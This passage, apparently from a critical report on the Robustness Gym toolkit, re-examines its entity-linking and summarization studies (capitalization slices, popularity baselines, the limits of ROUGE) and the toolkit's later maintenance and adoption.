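Bootleg leads Microsoft by 12 points, and Microsoft leads the other commercial services by more than 16. Both versions of the study call Microsoft the next best system after Bootleg, but in the published figure WAT is second, 2.4 points ahead of Microsoft.

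Goel and colleagues also conclude that commercial systems trail academic ones by more than 10%. This holds for the best system of each kind (a gap of 11.9 points) and for the group averages (11.1 points), but the groups overlap. Microsoft beats REL by 15.6 points, and REL's overall score is close to Google's.

The distinction between commercial and academic systems is even less useful for rare entities. The study stresses that Google's recall falls from 73.3% on the head to 21.6% on the tail, but REL's falls almost as far, from 71.6% to 23.6%. Microsoft beats both WAT and REL on the tail. Goel and colleagues call Bootleg the most robust system, and it does have the highest scores, but its recall drops 19.9 points between head and tail, slightly more than Microsoft's 18.1.

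Google is strongest on popular entities. It scored 82.7% on names among the 800 most popular, 11 points above Microsoft and about one point below Bootleg. WAT scored highest on these names, at 88.1%.

### How far the test favoured Bootleg

Christopher Ré worked on Robustness Gym, Bootleg and *Goodwill Hunting*, and Laurel Orr was first author of the Bootleg paper and second author of *Goodwill Hunting*. The slices also come from the Bootleg paper, where they select the kinds of clue that Bootleg was designed to use. In a footnote to the January preprint, Goel and colleagues concede that Bootleg's robustness "may partly be a consequence" of these slices. *Goodwill Hunting* repeats the claim that Bootleg is robust without this caveat.

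The slices matter little to the comparison. Bootleg leads Microsoft by 12.1 points on torso entities overall. Its lead is smaller on sentences that mention a related entity (9.4) and on lists of entities of one type (10.8), although Bootleg was meant to exploit both clues. It is larger where two candidates are about equally popular (14.1) and where the most popular candidate is wrong (16.3). Bootleg also leads on the full dataset, without any slicing.

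The choice of dataset probably favored Bootleg. Its developers trained it to predict Wikipedia's links one sentence at a time, which is also the task in the first test. Goel and colleagues excluded REL from the AIDA test because it was trained on the same kind of data, but kept Bootleg in the Wikipedia test. *Goodwill Hunting* doesn't specify whether the 37,492 sentences were absent from Bootleg's training data. REL and WAT also draw on Wikipedia, so Bootleg's advantage is one of degree, but REL loses much of the benefit of comparing links across a document if it receives a single sentence.

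AIDA is a useful check because the off-the-shelf Bootleg had no such advantage there. It still came first with 66.0, but its lead over WAT shrank from 9.5 points to 1.3.

### Capital letters

The AIDA scores below are macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The capitalization columns cover sentences in which all or none of the labelled names are capitalized.

| System | All sentences | All names capitalized | No names capitalized | NBA | NFL | NHL |
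|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon with string matching | 52.5 | 54.6 | 49.6 | 7.1 | 30.1 | 19.8 |
| Google | 48.5 | 54.1 | 38.2 | 9.3 | 24.1 | 9.0 |
| Microsoft | 54.7 | 66.0 | 35.7 | 8.3 | 20.7 | 13.8 |
| Bootleg | 66.0 | 68.2 | 62.0 | 68.6 | 52.8 | 46.9 |
| WAT | 64.7 | 63.2 | 67.7 | 77.2 | 25.7 | 67.4 |
| POP | 56.4 | 56.1 | 56.3 | 13.9 | 25.4 | 18.2 |
| Number of sentences | 2,460 | 1,400 | 909 | 99 | 65 | 107 |

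Without capitals, Google loses 15.9 points, Microsoft 30.3, Amazon 5 and Bootleg 6.2. The researchers call Amazon and Bootleg stable. The January preprint mistakenly says that Google and Amazon are sensitive to capitals, though it lists Amazon among the stable systems a few lines later. *Goodwill Hunting* corrects this to Google and Microsoft.

A later study raises doubts about what the slice contains. In *A Fair and In-Depth Evaluation of Existing End-to-End Entity Linking Systems*, Bast, Hertel and Prange (2023) counted 5,616 names in the same test set and reported that 0% were in lower case, which means at most 28 names after rounding. But 909 sentences without a capitalized name must contain at least 909 names, so nearly all of those must be something other than lower-case names.

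The names classed as not capitalized are probably in block capitals, as in news-agency headlines. A program that defines "capitalized" as one capital followed by small letters would reject "LINCOLN" as well as "lincoln". If so, the result shows that Google's and Microsoft's systems had trouble with headlines, and it is poor evidence of how they handle text typed without capitals.

The drop is probably due to the unusual capitalization. POP scores 56.1 and 56.3 on the two groups, so the sentences without capitalized names don't seem to be harder in other respects.

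This slice accounts for almost all of Microsoft's deficit on AIDA. On sentences with ordinary capitalization, Microsoft scored 66.0, which is 2.2 points behind Bootleg and ahead of WAT. If it had also scored 66.0 on the other 909 sentences, its overall score would have been 65.9, level with Bootleg's.

### The popularity baseline

POP beat every commercial service on AIDA, finishing 1.7 points ahead of the closest, Microsoft. Goel and colleagues call this somewhat surprising and suggest that commercial systems return the more popular answer instead of doing the difficult work of telling candidates apart. As evidence, they note that POP and the services fail on the same slices, which cover American basketball, football and ice hockey. In a basketball score, for example, "Boston" means the Celtics, but the most popular candidate is the city.

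The 1.7-point lead is small, equivalent to about 42 of 2,460 sentences. If sentences are scored from 0 to 1 and the difference between the two systems' scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 across sentences, the 95% margin of error is about 2 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

Microsoft beats POP by 9.9 points on sentences with ordinary capitalization but trails it by 20.6 points on the other 909. The other two services trail POP on both groups.

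The Wikipedia results test the explanation more directly. A system that always returned the most popular candidate would score about 0% on the "unpopular" names, because that answer is wrong for those names. Microsoft found the right article for 45% of them, slightly more than WAT, and Google found it for 22%. So neither commercial system always picks the most popular candidate, though Google may rely heavily on popularity.

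The sports slices don't show whether the systems prefer popular answers, because F1 falls both when a system links "Boston" to the city instead of the team and when it misses the name. Microsoft's 8.3 on basketball could come from missing names in score tables printed in block capitals. The researchers would need to count wrong links and missed names separately.

*Goodwill Hunting* also claims that all systems degrade significantly on ice hockey, but WAT scored higher there (67.4) than overall (64.7).

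### Different scores for the same system

As in the SNLI report, two systems' scores on one row are comparable. The scores that developers had published themselves are not.

Orr and colleagues report an F1 of 96.8 for Bootleg on AIDA, compared with 66.0 in *Goodwill Hunting*. They had fine-tuned Bootleg on AIDA's training articles and used a standard list of candidates. Their task was also narrower, since a disambiguation system is given the positions of the names and doesn't have to find them. For WAT, van Hulst and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 70.8 on the same test set, compared with 64.7 in the Robustness Report. Bootleg's published score is 42 points above Microsoft's 54.7, but the gap under shared conditions was 11.3 points.

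The study relied almost entirely on subpopulations, one of the toolkit's four kinds of test. In *Goodwill Hunting*, Goel and colleagues say that researchers could have used other toolkits, such as CheckList or TextAttack, depending on their aims. Much of the benefit came from running six systems on the same test. The standard report also gave the size of every slice, which readers needed to work out how much the capitalization slice lowered Microsoft's overall score.

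### Repairing the sports errors

Even Bootleg often chose a country when the text meant its national team. For example, it linked "Republic of Ireland" to the country in a sentence about someone's years managing the team. *Goodwill Hunting* tests whether a user could fix such errors by changing the training data without changing the model's design.

The researchers trained a small version of Bootleg on Wikipedia sentences about countries and national teams. They then wrote a rule for names that Wikipedia links to a country. If a phrase such as "match against" came directly before the name, the rule changed the label to one of that country's national teams. It chose the team for the sport indicated by other entities in the sentence, or a random team if they didn't indicate one. The researchers then trained the model further on the relabelled data.

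The abstract reports a 25% absolute improvement in accuracy on sport-related errors. These errors were 216 mentions of teams, selected because the original model had mistaken them for countries, so its accuracy on them was 0%. The repaired model got 53 of them right (24.54%).

Over the same test, the number of countries that the model mistook for teams rose by 53, from 201 to 254, an increase that the 25% figure leaves out. Judged by Wikipedia's labels, the repair replaced 53 errors of one kind with 53 of the other. Some of the new "errors" may be correct, since the researchers estimate that Wikipedia wrongly links 5.6% of names after strong sports phrases to countries. The change would also suit the service they had in mind, which answers questions about sport.

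### Later tests

Bast and colleagues tested six open linkers and a popularity baseline on five datasets, two of them new. REL came second with an average F1 of 67.7%, well above its 51.2% recall on Wikipedia in *Goodwill Hunting*. The popularity baseline, at 46.3%, beat TagMe, so commercial systems aren't the only ones that lose to such a baseline.

They also criticize AIDA because about 44% of its articles are about sport and a name like "France" often means a team, so developers can tune even simple methods to do well on it. About a fifth of the names in their own datasets are in lower case, so those datasets better test how systems handle names without capitals. *Unified Examination of Entity Linking in Absence of Candidate Sets* (2024) tests research systems as their developers released them, partly on news from 2020 with 924 entities that are not in the AIDA data.

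Neither comparison retests the Google, Microsoft and Amazon services. Companies can change a service without renaming it, so the 2021 scores apply only to the versions Goel and colleagues tested. Microsoft will stop supporting its entity-linking service on 1 September 2028 and advises customers to move to its name recognizer or to the general models on its Foundry platform.

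## Seven summarization models compared

In the last study of the January 2021 preprint, Goel and colleagues compared seven research models that summarize news articles. They didn't have to run the models, because Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues had already collected the summaries from the models' developers and released them in *SummEval* (2020).

The articles come from CNN/DailyMail, a dataset of news stories with human-written bullet-point summaries. Four of the models are extractive, meaning they build a summary from the article's sentences. Lead-3 copies the first three sentences. NeuSum and BanditSum pick sentences from anywhere in the article, and JECS picks sentences and then cuts phrases out of them. The other three, T5, BART and PEGASUS, are abstractive. They generate a summary word by word and can use words that aren't in the article.

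As in the entity-linking study, two models' scores on one slice are comparable, but it is harder to say what the scores measure.

### Scoring a summary by its words

An article has no single correct summary, so testers usually compute ROUGE, a family of scores for how much wording a model's summary shares with a reference summary that a person wrote for the same article. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

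ROUGE precision is the share of words in the model's summary that also appear in the reference, and ROUGE recall is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the summary. Suppose the reference is "guard falls outside palace" and a model writes "the guard slipped outside the palace on Thursday". The two share three words, so ROUGE-1 precision is 3/8, recall is 3/4, and F1 is 0.5. ROUGE-2 is 0 because no pair of neighbouring words matches. "Slipped" doesn't count as a match for "falls", although both describe the same event.

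If the reference has m words, the model's summary has k words, and the two share o words, F1 simplifies to 2o/(m + k). In the example, that is 2 × 3/(4 + 8) = 0.5. The Robustness Report for this study gives ROUGE-1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

### Five properties of a reference summary

Goel and colleagues sorted the articles into subpopulations with five formulas. Each formula uses both the article A and its label, the reference summary S, which has N sentences.

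- **Abstractiveness** = 1 − ROUGE precision(A, S). Here the precision is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the article.
- **Distillation** = 1 − ROUGE recall(A, S). Here the recall is the share of the article's words that also occur in the reference.
- **Position** = Σ match(j) / N, where match(j) is the number of the article sentence most similar to sentence j of the reference.
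- **Dispersion** = Σ (match(j) − μ)² / N, where μ is the position.
- **Order** = the Spearman rank correlation between match(1), …, match(N) and 1, …, N.

The first two formulas compare the reference with the article, which is an unusual use of ROUGE because it involves no model. In the guard example, if the article contains "guard", "outside" and "palace" but not "falls", the abstractiveness of the reference is 1/4. Goel and colleagues also allow versions with ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, which can put different articles in the slice. For example, a reference that reuses the article's words in a new order has an abstractiveness of 0 with ROUGE-1 but a high one with ROUGE-2.

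The other three formulas need a similarity score, such as ROUGE-1, for every pair of an article sentence and a reference sentence. Robustness Gym has a built-in matrix for these scores, so a tester can compute them once and reuse them for all three.

Suppose a reference's three sentences match article sentences 1, 2 and 9. The position is (1 + 2 + 9)/3 = 4. The dispersion is (9 + 4 + 25)/3, or about 12.7. The order is 1 because the reference follows the article's sequence.

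If the matches are 9, 1 and 2 instead, the position and dispersion stay the same, because neither formula depends on their order. The ranks are now 3, 1 and 2, which differ from 1, 2 and 3 by 2, −1 and −1. The squared differences add to 6, and Spearman's formula gives 1 − 6 × 6/(3 × 8) = −0.5.

Position alone can be misleading, because three reference sentences that all match article sentence 4 also have a position of 4, with a dispersion of 0. Lead-3 would copy two of the three matched sentences in the original example, but in this one it would miss sentence 4.

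### How the models scored

All seven models scored lowest on the most distilled summaries, those that leave out the most of the article. They also did badly on the most abstractive summaries and well on the least abstractive. On the most abstractive slice, T5 and Lead-3 each scored 9 points below their overall scores. The preprint's abstract gives the drops as "9%+", but they are in points. Relative to the overall ROUGE-1 scores that Fabbri and colleagues published (44.8 for T5 and 39.9 for Lead-3), the drops are about 20% and 23%.

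Goel and colleagues compared articles whose summaries draw on early sentences with articles whose summaries draw on late ones. Every extractive model scored more than 9 points lower on the late group, while PEGASUS, an abstractive model, scored 5.9 points lower. They concluded that abstractive models have less positional bias. They also sorted the articles by length and number of named entities, and reported that the models struggled when there were more entities.

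Robustness Gym reports, as a surprise, that the seven models' scores rose and fell on the same slices, although the models work in very different ways. T5, which unlike Lead-3 can choose its own words, had no relative advantage on the summaries that seem to call for rewording.

### Why a copying model must lose on abstractive slices

This result is less surprising because the slices and the scores both depend on the reference summary. An article enters the "most abstractive" slice when its reference contains many words that aren't in the article. ROUGE scores a model by how many of the reference's words it produces, and a model that only copies can't produce the ones missing from the article.

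If a reference has m words and abstractiveness a, measured with single words, a model can copy at most (1 − a)m of them. The F1 of a copied summary of k words therefore can't exceed 2(1 − a)m/(m + k). For a 50-word reference and a 60-word summary, the limit is 82 points if a is 0.1 and 55 points if a is 0.4. Real models score well below both limits, but a lower limit still reduces their scores. A model that always found half of the available words would score 41 on the first article and 27 on the second, even though it was equally good at choosing what to copy.

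The argument applies to T5 almost as much as to Lead-3. Fabbri and colleagues found that 97.8% of the words in T5's summaries come from the article, compared with 98.3% for Lead-3. The two differ mainly in the length of the passages they copy, which averaged 13 words for T5 and 58 for Lead-3. T5 could reword the article but seldom used words from outside it, so an equal loss on both is about what the formula predicts.

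Rewording would not gain a model much either. If it wrote "tumbles" where the reference has "falls", ROUGE would give it no more credit than a model that copied "slipped". Abstractive models may really be bad at abstraction, but ROUGE scores on this slice can't separate that from the effect of counting matching words.

Some references in the slice are probably not abstractive in the ordinary sense. Fabbri and colleagues found that CNN/DailyMail references often contain links and teasers for other stories. Two of the five sentences in a reference about the footballer Radamel Falcao are advertisements, including "click here for the latest manchester united news". Such words don't appear in the article, so they raise the reference's measured abstractiveness. A good summarizer should leave them out, but doing so lowers its ROUGE score.

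The most distilled slice has a similar problem with length. Distillation is high when the reference is short compared with the article, because either the article is long or the reference is short. Lead-3's summaries averaged 87 words. Even if a summary of that length contained every word of the reference, its F1 could reach at most 96 against an 80-word reference and 63 against a 40-word one. A long article gives a model more chances to choose the wrong material but doesn't lower this limit. The fall on this slice reflects both real difficulty and the F1 formula, and the preprint has no breakdown that would separate them.

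The finding about position is better supported. A copying model can choose late sentences as easily as early ones, so the metric doesn't inherently put it at a disadvantage. The models are also compared on the same two groups of articles, so any difference in difficulty between the groups affects all of them. One weakness of the formula is that it uses the raw sentence number, so only long articles can have a very late position. Another is that it always returns a matching sentence, even for an advertisement that resembles nothing in the article.

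Goel and colleagues' evidence for shared errors consists of averages over slices. These averages can't show whether the seven models make the same mistakes on individual articles or only lose points on the same slices because the references there are hard to match.

### The preprint's caution and the expert ratings

Goel and colleagues saw part of this problem. They write that current metrics probably miss some meaningful differences between models, and in the preprint's introduction they treat the similar errors as a sign of that. Their caution was well informed, since Caiming Xiong co-wrote both the preprint and *SummEval*. But they claim in the abstract, without qualification, that the models "struggle on examples that require abstraction and distillation". If ROUGE can't detect meaningful differences between models, it is weak evidence for that claim too.

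Fabbri and colleagues, whose collection supplied the summaries, also asked three people who had written about summarization to rate summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 5. They rated qualities including relevance (whether the summary selects the important content) and coherence (whether its sentences fit together). The ratings cover six of the seven models and the reference summaries. The PEGASUS row is for one of the versions in the collection, but Goel and colleagues don't specify which.

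| Summaries | ROUGE-1 | Words taken from the article | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 39.9 | 98.3% | 4.14 | 4.16 |
| NeuSum | 41.3 | 98.2% | 3.82 | 3.22 |
| BanditSum | 41.4 | 98.4% | 3.81 | 3.28 |
| JECS | 41.4 | 98.7% | not rated | not rated |
| T5 | 44.8 | 97.8% | 4.23 | 4.00 |
| BART | 44.2 | 97.7% | 4.25 | 4.18 |
| PEGASUS | 44.1 | 94.4% | 4.27 | 4.09 |
| CNN/DailyMail references | – | – | 3.77 | 3.26 |

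The experts rated the reference summaries less relevant than those from all six models, so a model could improve its ROUGE score by writing summaries that the experts liked less.

ROUGE-1 and the relevance ratings agree on the better model in nine of the 15 pairs that can be formed from the six rated models. These are the nine pairs that compare T5, BART or PEGASUS with an extractive model. In four of the six pairs where they disagree, the relevance ratings differ by 0.04 or less, so the disagreement means little. The other two pairs compare Lead-3 with NeuSum and BanditSum. Lead-3 has the lowest ROUGE score of all, but the experts rated its relevance 0.32 above NeuSum's and 0.33 above BanditSum's.

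Lead-3 never uses anything after the third sentence, but the experts still considered its choice of content nearly as good as T5's. On these news stories, this positional bias mattered less to readers than the gap of more than 9 points suggests.

### Whether ROUGE agrees with human judgement

Researchers usually measure the agreement between ROUGE and human rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of system pairs that ROUGE and people rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the six models above, tau is (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2.

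Doubts about ROUGE on this dataset predate Robustness Gym. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) reported that ROUGE correlated weakly with human ratings, and tried using 1, 5 and 10 references per article. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) tested several metrics on 500 articles and found that all of them correlated poorly with human ratings of individual summaries. Its ratings came from paid online workers, which may explain part of the result. Fabbri and colleagues collected ratings from both online workers and experts, and found almost no correlation between the two groups' ratings.

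Using their expert ratings and 11 references per article, Fabbri and colleagues found a tau of 0.41 between ROUGE-1 and relevance, meaning the two ranked about 71% of pairs the same way. The tau between ROUGE-1 and coherence was 0.25. Three metrics that need no reference had a tau of only 0.22 to 0.26 with relevance, so replacing ROUGE with one of them would not have made the slice results more reliable.

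ROUGE agrees much less with human ratings when two systems have similar scores. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, scored systems on all 11,490 test articles of CNN/DailyMail and compared the rankings with two sets of human ratings, one of them from *SummEval*. Over all pairs of systems, ROUGE's tau was 0.45 with one set and 0.73 with the other. For pairs less than 0.5 points apart on ROUGE-1, it fell to 0.08 and 0. In the papers they surveyed, a new system beat earlier ones by 0.5 points on average.

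They warn that few pairs are that close, and that the human ratings may be too noisy to rank such similar systems. Still, their result fits the seven models well. We can trust ROUGE to show that T5 is better than BanditSum, which scores 3.4 points lower, but not to rank T5, BART and PEGASUS, which are within 0.8 points of each other.

Some evidence does favour ROUGE. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) found a tau of 0.72 between ROUGE-L and human ratings of relevance on CNN/DailyMail, and concluded that automatic metrics can still give useful signals there. On XSUM, another news dataset, agreement was very low, which the paper attributes to bad references. ROUGE-L also agreed with people less well across groups of models than within a group of similar models, and Goel and colleagues' comparison of extractive with abstractive models is across groups.

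*References Matter* (2025) tested how much the choice of reference affects system rankings. It used the 100 *SummEval* articles, which have 11 human-written summaries each, and added summaries from four newer language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. It ranked the systems 100 times, each time with one randomly chosen reference per article, the number that CNN/DailyMail supplies. The ROUGE rankings agreed with each other only weakly to moderately. The paper also tested BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words. When ROUGE used the closest of several references, it needed 5 to 10 of them to become as stable as BERTScore was with one.

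They also scored each human summary against the other human summaries of the same article. On average, the human summaries' ROUGE-1 scores for one article spanned about 35 points, while the models' scores spanned under 20. So who wrote the reference can change an article's score more than which model wrote the summary. Averaging over many articles removes most of this variation when it is random, but not when a slice selects articles because their references are unusual.

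The problem is worse with the newest models. The same study hired three master's students to rate summaries of 48 texts from 12 genres, and they often preferred the language models' summaries to the human ones. Their ratings of individual summaries correlated weakly or not at all with the automatic metrics, and extra references didn't improve the correlation. That part of the study covers only four models, too few to show whether ROUGE would rank whole systems badly. The study recommends metrics that use a trained model whenever a dataset has one reference per text.

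Most of these studies test whether ROUGE ranks different systems correctly on the same articles. Goel and colleagues' main claim, that each model does worse when a summary requires abstraction, relies instead on comparing one model's scores on different articles, each with its own reference. The closest evidence is the weak correlations for individual summaries, which don't support the claim.

A direct test would be to sort the 100 expert-rated articles by abstractiveness and check whether the experts also gave the models lower marks on the most abstractive ones. The most abstractive tenth would contain only ten articles, enough to reveal a large drop in quality but not a small one.

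## Whether results became comparable after 2021

Goel and colleagues could compare seven summarization models without running them because Fabbri and colleagues had already published the models' outputs. Research groups need similar preparation to compare robustness results. They have to use the toolkit, exchange their TestBenches, and still be able to open and score those files years later.

### Nine versions, the last in September 2021

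Goel and colleagues released Robustness Gym through PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Safety CLI, a company that tracks security flaws in software, lists nine versions on its *Robustnessgym* page, including three alpha releases. The last version, 0.1.3, came out on 30 September 2021, about eight months after the toolkit's launch. The toolkit's PyPI page still offered that version in November 2025.

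In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026), Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues examined the public code repositories of 28 tools. They counted a repository as active if its main branch had changed in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five repositories were active, 22 were inactive, and one had become read-only. Robustness Gym's repository was inactive and had last changed in 2021.

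Robustness Gym also became inactive sooner than most. A tool counts as inactive 180 days after its last change. The median time from first change to inactivity was 40.6 months, excluding the read-only repository. Robustness Gym's first change was in 2020 and its last in 2021, so it lasted at most 30 months.

Users' reports suggest that this package didn't always work, although Owotogbe and colleagues point out that software can still work when nobody changes it. A late-2024 copy of the project's public record at Ecosyste.ms lists 17 issues. The 12 numbered up to 72 are closed, and the five later ones are open. In one of the open issues, from about 2022, a user could not import the package.

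About a year later, another user could not import `Dataset`, probably because version 0.1.3 had replaced that class but the documentation's introductory examples still use it. In August 2026 the Robustness Gym documentation still described the toolkit as "under active development".

The failure to import the whole package is harder to explain, but an open request from the same period suggests one possible cause. The account in Jesse Vig's name proposed limiting Robustness Gym to version 2.0.0 or earlier of Hugging Face's datasets library. Without such a limit, an installer can fetch a newer version whose changes break Robustness Gym. The developers had not merged the request when Ecosyste.ms made its copy.

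Safety CLI recommends version 0.1.3, but only because it lists no security flaws for that version. A determined user could probably still run it with libraries from autumn 2021, but they would have to work out which versions are compatible. That is a lot of work for someone who only wants to check a published score.

### The data library outgrew the toolkit

The part of Robustness Gym that stores data outlasted the rest. In early 2021 the developers began replacing the `Dataset` class with their own data structure, called Mosaic and later Meerkat. Ecosyste.ms lists 18 proposed code changes between the last alpha release and version 0.1.0, and judging by their titles, 15 of them concern the new structure. Some let it hold new kinds of data, such as numerical arrays too large for memory, and others fixed how it copied or saved tables.

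Eyuboglu, Desai and Goel introduced Meerkat in a blog post when the project was less than three months old. They wrote that its main class, `DataPanel`, "lets you evaluate models carefully with Robustness Gym". Two years later, *Meerkat and the Path to Foundation Models as a Reliable Software Abstraction* (2023), a post from Hazy Research, the Stanford lab behind both projects, presented Meerkat as a library for exploring text, images and other unstructured data using foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT-3).

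Most of the later effort clearly went into Meerkat. According to Ecosyste.ms, Meerkat's repository dates from May 2021 and originally belonged to the Robustness Gym account. By March 2025 it had 1,404 code changes, the latest from December 2024. Owotogbe and colleagues count 48 for Robustness Gym. That figure probably understates the work, because Ecosyste.ms' *robustness-gym / robustness-gym issue stats* lists 65 merged pull requests (proposed changes that the developers accepted), some of which must have gone to branches other than the main one.

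Meerkat kept the idea of a slice but used it for a different purpose. Hazy Research suggest that a foundation model could find the slices of data on which another model keeps making mistakes, so that a developer can examine and understand them. This is useful for improving one model, but it doesn't require a fixed, numbered collection of slices on which other teams can score their models. Meerkat's later instructions don't mention a TestBench or a Robustness Report.

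The two projects' interfaces also diverged. The instructions for Robustness Gym 0.1.3 load data into a `DataPanel`, while Meerkat's later instructions use a `DataFrame`. Running 0.1.3 with a version of Meerkat that no longer has `DataPanel` would cause an error.

### An offshoot for recommender systems

Salesforce's *RGRecSys* applied the approach to recommender systems, which predict which films or products a person will like. Zohreh Ovaisi and five co-authors, including Caiming Xiong, who also co-wrote the Robustness Gym preprint, presented it at the 2022 WSDM conference. Its code doesn't appear to use Robustness Gym itself, since that package is not in its list of required software.

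Some of its tests match the four kinds that Goel and colleagues described. A tester can score a recommender only on a subpopulation, such as students or users with more than 50 recorded interactions. A tester can also transform the test data, for example by replacing each user's age with a random value up to 20% higher or lower.

Other tests change the training data. A tester can delete a quarter of the interactions of every user who has more than ten, or run a "random attack" that alters 10% of the training interactions. Neither is an adversarial attack by Goel and colleagues' definition, because nobody searches for changes that make a particular model fail. Neither produces a slice, because the test examples stay the same and the model changes. To compare results, two teams would have to train on identically altered data, which sharing test examples doesn't ensure.

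RGRecSys requires exactly version 0.2.1 of RecBole, the library that supplies its models, but sets only minimum versions for its other requirements. Fixing the RecBole version prevents later changes in the library from affecting old results, but also excludes any models added to RecBole since. Salesforce made the repository read-only on 16 June 2025.

### Evidence of use

Rajani told VentureBeat in 2021 that she hoped the toolkit would make robustness testing "a standard component in the machine learning pipeline". One indirect sign of how far this happened is the number of stars, which work like public bookmarks, that users gave the code's repository on GitHub. Owotogbe and colleagues sorted the stars by year. The table compares Robustness Gym with three other tools for testing language systems, including TextFlint (2021).

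| Tool | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Last code change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness Gym | 0 | 349 | 58 | 22 | 7 | 8 | 2021 |
| TextFlint | 0 | 503 | 69 | 43 | 20 | 13 | 2022 |
| OpenAttack | 146 | 232 | 115 | 110 | 90 | 70 | 2022 |
| TextAttack | 1,093 | 622 | 417 | 449 | 424 | 332 | 2025 |

Robustness Gym received 78% of its 445 stars in the year of its launch, and TextFlint 77% of its 652. Interest in the two attack frameworks lasted much longer. Lack of maintenance can't fully explain the difference, because OpenAttack's developers stopped working on it in 2022 and it still gained 70 stars in 2025. People may keep looking for a particular published attack after its software has aged, while a general interface is easier to replace with a few lines of their own code, but four tools are too few to establish this.

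Bug reports are a better sign that someone tried to run the software. Thirteen people filed issues, including two of its developers, so at least 11 outsiders tried it and ran into trouble or had a question. Hardly any outsiders helped to build it. Of the 71 pull requests, 67 came from project members, two from an automated program and two from outsiders.

None of these figures counts studies that used the toolkit. A researcher can run a Python package without leaving a star or a bug report, and companies rarely publish their internal tests, so a low star count is not evidence that nobody used it. Direct evidence would come from reading the papers that cite Robustness Gym and checking whether each team only mentioned it, ran it, published a report, or scored its model on another group's TestBench. The last of these matters most for comparability, and stars and bug reports don't measure it.

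One project, the Ludwig Benchmarking Toolkit (LBT), did build Robustness Gym into its software, using it to score models on subpopulations. *Personalized Benchmarking with the Ludwig Benchmarking Toolkit* (Narayan, Molino and colleagues, 2021) describes how LBT trains several models on a user's choice of tasks and compares them by accuracy, cost, speed and other measures. LBT uses TextAttack to score models on altered inputs. Goel and Ré worked on both Robustness Gym and LBT, so this is weak evidence of adoption by outsiders.

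Narayan and colleagues illustrate the link with a check for bias in systems that detect offensive language. A tester defines a slice of posts containing words particular to African American Vernacular English and measures whether the systems label those posts offensive more often than other posts. A Robustness Report prints the figure needed for this check, the share of predictions for each label, beside the accuracy. But the two groups of posts may really contain different shares of offensive posts, so a fairer test would use only posts that people had judged inoffensive. Another team could also use a different list of words and get a different slice with the same name.

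Their main experiment compared seven models on nine datasets. The robustness result in their introduction, that BERT was the least robust to adversarial attacks, comes from the kind of test that LBT leaves to TextAttack.

LBT also addresses unequal tuning, which Robustness Gym doesn't. Suppose a team tries 100 training settings for one model and 10 for another, and the first model scores higher on every slice. The team can compare the two trained models by these scores, but can't conclude that the first model's design is better. LBT gives every model the same data split, preprocessing and tuning budget, and saves the settings in a file so others can repeat the experiment.

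### What a shared TestBench preserves

The case that Robustness Gym made results more comparable is strongest within a single study. The entity-linking comparison tested six systems on the same names and reported the slice sizes, so readers can check its conclusions. Those scores remain comparable with one another whatever happens to the software.

A saved TestBench could allow comparisons with models that did not exist in 2021. For example, BERT scored 79.5% on the 39 SNLI pairs that have a negation in the premise. If the team that tested BERT published the finished pairs as plain text, a team in 2026 could score its own model on them with any software and compare the results. Robustness Gym could support this, since Ecosyste.ms lists an early change that let the toolkit write a dataset as JSON Lines, a text format with one example per line.

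If the earlier team published only its recipe, which might be the dataset's name, the SliceBuilder's name and a version number, the new team has to rebuild the slice. The old package might no longer run, and a new program with a slightly different list of negation words might find 37 of the original 39 pairs and three others. BERT got 31 of the original 39 right. It would get 29 to 31 of the remaining 37 right, depending on which two pairs were lost, and up to three of the new ones. Its score on the rebuilt slice could therefore be anywhere from 29/40 to 34/40, or 72.5% to 85%, even though BERT had not changed.

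The 2026 team could try to settle the matter by rerunning BERT on the 40 pairs, but only if the earlier team also published the trained model. Otherwise it has to compare its own score on 40 pairs with an old score on 39 partly different ones, and with so few examples the difference between the scores would be very hard to interpret.

Transformed slices depend even more on the stored texts, since a random transformation produces new texts on every run. But the file that stores them has to remain readable. A file that holds Python objects may open only with the classes that wrote it, and Robustness Gym changed its main data class between its early versions and 0.1.3.

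Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording robustness tools in an AI bill of materials, a proposed inventory of the models, data and software in a system. Each entry would give the tool's repository, exact version and state of maintenance, along with the date and the versions of the libraries it depends on. The published SNLI report names the tool but gives none of these details. With such a record, the 2026 team could at least try to recreate the old environment.

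### What the interface left to each team

Even a complete software record would not solve the problems that caused the most trouble in the earlier comparisons. It can't show that labels copied from the original texts are correct for the altered ones, and it can't make two attacks equally severe. In the TextFooler experiments, changed conditions alone produced differences of more than 80 points.

Robustness Gym lets the tester choose the subpopulations, transformations, evaluation sets and adversarial attacks. This flexibility was arguably the aim, because a team with an unusual product needs tests that no standard collection contains. The Salesforce sentiment team, for example, learned about its own topics and kinds of noise, which a fixed public benchmark would not have covered.

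A tool that lets each team build the tests it needs will normally lead different teams to build different tests. The shared interface made it easier for one team to compare several models. For two teams to compare their results, they also had to agree on what the tests contained, and the toolkit's main way of getting them to agree was the Standard Report. Even the published example of that report has an attack row whose target nobody outside the project can identify.

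### Benchmarks that fix more of the test

Other projects gave up some flexibility and fixed more of the test in advance. Adversarial GLUE gives every model the same attacked texts, with labels that crowdworkers confirmed. But the texts were hard for particular models from 2021, and a newer model that does well on them might still fail if attacked directly.

RobustBench takes a different approach for programs that classify images. It is a benchmark with a public ranking, and its developers describe it as standardized. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of robustbench* covers version 1.0, which added two rankings for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One is for "common corruption", such as noise or blur. The other is for attacks that respect a limit called L-infinity. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the limit requires

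max over i of |x′(i) − x(i)| ≤ ε,

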